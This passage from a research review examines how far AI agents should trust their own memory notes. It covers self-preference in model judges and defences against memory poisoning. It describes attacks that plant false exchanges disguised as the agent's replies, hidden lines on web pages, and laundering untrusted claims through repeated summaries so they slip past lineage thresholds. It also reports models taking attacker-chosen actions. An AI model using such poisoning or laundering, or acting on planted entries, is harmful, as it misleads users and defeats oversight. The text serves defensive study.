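With hedged wording, the label effect is 7 points, half as large as with firm wording, and the author effect is 1 point. Reliance averages 48 points for firm notes and 15.5 for hedged notes, so in this example the wording matters more than the author and the label combined. A developer who wanted to reduce reliance on guesses could do more by keeping the word "may" than by changing the label.

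The 4-point author effect has two possible explanations. The reader may favour its own sentences, or its sentences may be more convincing, as Qwen's notes were more useful to both models. Having the other model read all the notes too would show which is right. If it also relies 4 points more on the first reader's sentences, those sentences are more convincing to both models. If it relies 4 points more on its own sentences, each model favours its own.

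Existing designs could improve the experiment. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) randomly assigned good or bad outcomes to a scripted decision of known quality and had a model write a lesson from the result. Copies of the same model then made a decision with identical evidence and only the memory item changed, which separates the effect of the lesson from the effect of the evidence. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) had a model take over another's session history partway through a series of tasks. It also reported results for just the cases in which both models had succeeded and failed in the same earlier sessions. A similar restriction would keep one author's notes from seeming more reliable just because that author had done better work.

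A test would need to compare more than two versions of a note. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) examined which features help a claim keep its tentative status when a model condenses a memory, using six forms of the same sixty claims. The total effect was nearly the same in Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, but different features produced it. Wording accounted for the effect in Haiku but had no effect in Sonnet, and only labels worked the same way in both. The effects of author, label and wording in a crossed experiment could also differ between models, so an average over several models might describe none of them.

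The interaction would take the most runs to detect. With the invented rates for firm wording, an experiment would need about 85 independent runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting the 14-point label effect at the usual 5% significance level, and about 4,200 for the 4-point interaction. Using the same customers in every version would reduce these numbers, but memory studies are often much smaller. So and colleagues, for example, gave each model 35 tasks per version, which is enough to detect the very large effects they found but not an effect of a few points.

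For sentences as short as the one about the enterprise plan, the two models would also sometimes write exactly the same words. The true author could not make any difference in those cases, because the reader would see identical tokens. Any extra reliance on the agent's own note would have to come from the label or from something else in the prompt that identifies the note as its own.

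## How much weight an agent's own notes deserve

An agent's own notes sometimes deserve more weight than other entries. If they are more reliable, an agent that weighted all entries equally would make worse decisions.

### Reasons to trust one's own note more

An agent may have good reason to trust its own notes if it knows how they were written. Suppose the support agent writes down a customer's plan only after looking up the account in the billing system. Its note is then evidence that the lookup took place, and deserves nearly as much trust as the billing system. This trust comes from the rule, so another model's notes would deserve it too if that model followed the same rule. An agent that also writes down guesses has no such reason to trust its notes. A new session can rely on the rule only if it learns that the rule applied, either from its instructions or from a field stored with the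 note.

Outsiders are also less likely to have planted the agent's own notes than entries taken from web pages. Suppose that honest entries are right 80% of the time, and that attackers planted a tenth of the entries from web pages, all of them false. An entry from a web page is then right 0.9 · 0.8 = 72% of the time. Knowing that no outsider tampered with an entry raises its chance of being right from 72% to 80%.

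Both reasons for trusting an agent's own note fail if the note only restates outside text. Suppose a customer could be on one of two plans, a web page is right about the plan 60% of the time, and the agent copies the page correctly 95% of the time. The note is then right 0.95 · 0.6 + 0.05 · 0.4 = 59% of the time. A reader who mistakes the note for the agent's own finding and assumes the usual 80% accuracy trusts it far too much.

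### What a second reading adds

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a note deserves. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how much more likely the note would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

odds after = odds before · P(note | claim true) / P(note | claim false).

Suppose there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the customer is on the enterprise plan. A writer who is right 80% of the time writes "enterprise" in 80% of cases where it is true and 20% of cases where it is false. The ratio of those rates is 4, so reading "enterprise" raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

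In a later session, the same model reads the note and finds it convincing. If it would have agreed with its own note whether or not the note was true, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the note is true stays at 80%, even after ten more readings. A second, independent opinion that is right 80% of the time would raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or 94%.

Real cases can fall in between. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the second reading simply repeats the first judgment, and assume that in the rest the model judges afresh and is right 80% of the time. The ratio for a second agreement is then

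[c + (1 − c) · 0.8] / [c + (1 − c) · 0.2].

If *c* is 0.5, agreement raises the probability from 80% to 86%. If *c* is 0.9, it rises only to 81%.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to medical image questions, some their own and some by the other five. Each check was in a new context that did not name the author. After adjustment for how lenient each model was as a checker and how convincing its errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the model had written it. A model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would then accept 37% to 68% of its own. The cause could be recognition, familiarity or a misunderstanding shared by writer and checker, but in each case the check is weakest on the errors that the writer makes.

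A recheck can still add some new information. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that the probabilities a model had given to its answer's tokens only weakly predicted whether it would later endorse that answer (0.668 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). The confidence it stated in words was a much better predictor. The researchers infer that the model evaluates its answer partly independently of the process that produced it. But revision succeeded only about 28–40% of the time. A model that rechecks an answer can also work through the question again, but the support agent can't work out a customer's plan from a six-word note.

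An independent source adds much more evidence. If the billing system is right 99% of the time and also shows the enterprise plan, the odds rise from 4 to 1 (80%) to 396 to 1 (99.7%). If it shows a different plan, the probability falls to about 4%.

### The channel a text came through and whether it is true

A trust label that records the channel a text came through, such as a user's message or a web page, does not show that the text is true. Software has to check a claim against other evidence to verify it.

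In *Utility Under Attack*, published in August 2026, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi tested Aegis, an open-source memory system from the author's own company. Aegis labels user turns "internal" or higher, and labels tool results, web content and other agents' entries "untrusted". For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories, a model wrote three short exchanges containing a false answer. In one, a user who has 20 Spotify playlists asks how many they have, and the assistant answers 15. The false claim thus looked like one of the agent's own earlier replies, and only the trust label distinguished it from a real one.

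These exchanges made up 1.2% of the store but 20% of the text the system retrieved, because they reused the wording of the questions. They lowered accuracy from 85% to 30%. Aegis also screens new entries for attacks. The screening had caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test but rejected none of the 360 false exchanges. The exchanges contained no instructions, and detecting a wrong number would have required the correct one for comparison.

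Aegis then relies on the trust label when it ranks entries for retrieval. Leaving out some minor terms, an entry's score is

score = wₛ · similarity to the question + wₜ · trust,

where trust is 0.7 for internal entries and 0 for untrusted ones. With the default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, the label gave real entries an advantage of 0.15 · 0.7 = 0.105. The false entries were more similar to the questions by 0.32, which gave them 0.60 · 0.32 = 0.192, so they still ranked higher. With weights of 0.45 and 0.35, the real entries' advantage grew to 0.245 and the false entries' shrank to 0.144.

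| Contents of the store | Trust ignored | Default weight (0.15) | Higher weight (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real entries and 360 false ones | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, with many harmless real entries also labelled untrusted | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| Real entries only, with those containing the answers labelled untrusted | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

In the last row, the software treated a channel label as if it showed whether an entry was true. The entries were correct, but the higher weight kept every one that contained an answer out of the results, so the model usually replied that its memory did not contain the answer. The 70% in the second row is a best case, because no question depended on the harmless entries labelled untrusted.

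Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works in this formula and proposes capping the share of retrieved text that comes from untrusted channels, but has not built such a system. The test used one retrieval method, one model to answer the questions, and attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

An agent's own notes are hard to label by channel because the agent may be repeating what it read elsewhere. If software labels all of the agent's summaries as internal, a false claim from a web page gets that more trusted label when the agent summarises it. Karunanidhi assumed that attackers could not change labels in this way, but also discusses Yedidel Louck's argument that they can.

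### Memory that tracks where a note came from

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, address this by recording which entries the agent had retrieved when it wrote a new one. These are the new entry's parents. Each entry has a level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry *e* takes the worst level among the parents that influenced it enough:

level(e) = max { level(p) : w(p, e) > τ }.

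Here *w(p, e)* is an estimate of parent *p*'s influence on the entry, and τ is a threshold. Software outside the model then refuses sensitive actions, such as sending money, when they rely on an entry derived from an untrusted source. The agent can still use the entry to answer questions. Each entry also has a cryptographic signature, but this proves only that the agent wrote the summary. A summary that repeats an attacker's claim would still have a valid signature.

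To test the system with real models, Ouyang and Hou had an agent summarise an outside document in one session and retrieve only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the sensitive action the attacker wanted in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 2 of 10. With lineage tracking, neither did, although with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28%. The system also stopped all three kinds of attack in a simulation, but the simulated agent's behaviour was scripted, so this shows only that the rules work as designed.

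The overhead is small. Storing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.7 milliseconds. Using a model to estimate each parent's influence adds one model call every time the agent writes an entry.

By default, the system fully trusts any entry with no recorded parent above the influence threshold, which is a weakness. An attack therefore succeeds if the agent stores a claim without recording its source. It can also succeed if the claim passes through several summaries, because the estimated influence may fall at each step. In one test, the estimate started at 0.9 and fell by 30% per step, reaching 0.22 at the fifth summary, below the threshold of 0.3. The default thus gives full authority to the agent's unsourced notes, which deserve it least. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on notes without parents, but it also blocks legitimate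 instructions that a user has stored directly.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, extend such limits to the agent's answers. Their system sorts claims into five kinds according to how much they commit the agent to: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. It also gives each claim an authority, the strongest kind that its source may establish. A user's own words can establish a permission, while a web page can establish only a description of what the page states. A claim counts as the weaker of the two:

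level = min(kind, authority).

A review page might contain a hidden line with the claim that Alice's team has approved a password manager called LockNest. If Alice asks what was in the review, the agent can report the line. If she asks which password manager to buy, the system leaves the line out of the prompt, because only text with at least the authority of a preference can inform that answer. Anything the agent writes gets the lowest authority of any text in its context at the time, so the agent can't turn the line into Alice's decision by summarising it.

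Li and colleagues compared SAFE-Mem with other defences on MPBench, a benchmark of attacks on agent memory. The table gives their results with GPT-5.6-terra. An attack succeeds if the agent's answer endorses or acts on the planted claim. Recall is how often the agent remembers what the user asked it to. The last column is accuracy on questions about long conversations with no attack.

| Defence | Attack success | Recall | Accuracy without attacks |
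|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 50.2% |
| MemLineage | 24.6% | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| Louck's system, which withholds everything derived from outside text | 2.7% | 9.6% | 50.2% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% | 61.3% |

MemLineage has little effect here because it restricts sensitive actions, while this test scores answers. SAFE-Mem showed a similar pattern on the three other models, lowering attack success from 10.9–49.8% to 1.5–6.2%. It needed 18–20% more model calls than a system without a defence. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from keeping the speakers' original words alongside the extracted claims. The gain isn't uniform, and in a separate test with GPT-4o mini, SAFE-Mem did worse than ordinary memory on questions about user preferences (16.7% against 33.3%).

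Withholding forbidden claims from the model worked better than labelling them, because a label only works if the model follows it. When the researchers instead put the claims in the prompt with a label limiting their use, attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% for GPT-4o mini.

These systems do much less about an agent's honest mistakes. Suppose a customer writes "we may move to the enterprise plan next year" and the agent stores "customer is on the enterprise plan". The claim comes only from the customer's words, so SAFE-Mem gives it the customer's authority, and the misreading passes every check. A lie about the plan would pass too, because the system lets people establish facts about themselves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE-Mem controls authority but doesn't detect false claims.

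The benchmark used to test SAFE-Mem includes harmless documents that only suggest something about the user. With SAFE-Mem, the agent avoided presenting the suggestion as fact in 48.4% of these cases, compared with 35.1% without it, so it still made the mistake more than half the time.

### Notes linked to their evidence

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about honest mistakes by agents that write lessons from past tasks for use in later ones. The agent knows only whether a past task succeeded, so it has to guess which of its actions mattered and may guess wrong. The researchers collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model traced 52% of these failures to a lesson the agent had followed. In 20% the lesson itself was wrong, and in the others the agent had mostly misapplied a valid one.

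The WikiTrace system links each lesson in an agent's notes to a summary of the attempt it came from and to the full record of that attempt. The prompt tells the agent to open these when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. In one case, a lesson from a failed attempt at a Minecraft crafting task ruled out a method that works. The agent opened the record of a successful attempt, saw that the method had worked, and solved the task. An agent that had only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed.

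Checking a note against the record can add evidence even when the same model wrote the note, because the record contains what the environment returned, which doesn't depend on how the model interpreted it. If the support agent's note linked to the invoice, the agent could see that the invoice showed a large total but didn't name a plan.

Lee and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on eight sets of tasks, including household chores in a text-based game and shopping through simulated apps. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. On tasks that it usually solved without memory, the agent failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. Some of these failures are due to chance, since the agent failed 9.7% of the same tasks when it retried them without memory. Each task cost 17% more with the links than with the lessons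 alone.

The researchers credit the improvement to the links, but the prompts also differed, since only the WikiTrace prompt told the agent to check the records. WikiTrace scored higher even in runs where the agent opened no records, and the agent reported using fewer lessons in those runs. Part of the gain may therefore come from a more cautious prompt. The links helped most after something had gone wrong, such as when an action had failed or the agent doubted a lesson. When the agent opened a record for such a reason, it scored 10.4 points higher than with the lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong.

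WikiTrace is not a defence against planted text. Its lessons came from the agent's own attempts, and its evaluation did not include attacks. If an agent copied a false claim from a web page into its notes, a link would lead back to that page. This would show that the claim was not the agent's own finding, but the agent would still need another source to check whether it was true.

### Correcting a judge's activations

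Mahbub and Feng reworded answers to hide their author. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Roytburg and other researchers left the answers unchanged and tried to reduce self-preference by editing a judge's activations while it compared them. Ackerman and Panickssery had used a similar edit to make a model claim or deny authorship.

The edit was unreliable when the judge was right to prefer its own answer or when its verdict was already unbiased. This is a serious limitation, because a correction should remove only the extra credit a judge gives its own answers over a matched peer's and leave the credit its better answers deserve. The judges' tendency to favour answers in one position also interfered with the signal, and the researchers suggest having judges rate answers one at a time.

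*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports better results for this kind of correction on biases in judges' scores. Subtracting a bias's direction from the activations brought the scores close to their values without the bias, and more than 93% of the judges' outputs remained valid. Editing along a random direction changed the scores by less than a tenth as much. Using the direction for a different type of bias had roughly half the effect of using the matching one, so a correction for one bias may also alter others.

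These edits require access to a model's activations, so developers who use a model only through an API can't make them. They also don't detect false notes, whether an attacker planted them or the agent made a mistake. At most, they remove the part of an agent's opinion of a note that comes from having written it. Kawada and Kellis's experiments with Llama suggest that even this may not change what the agent does.
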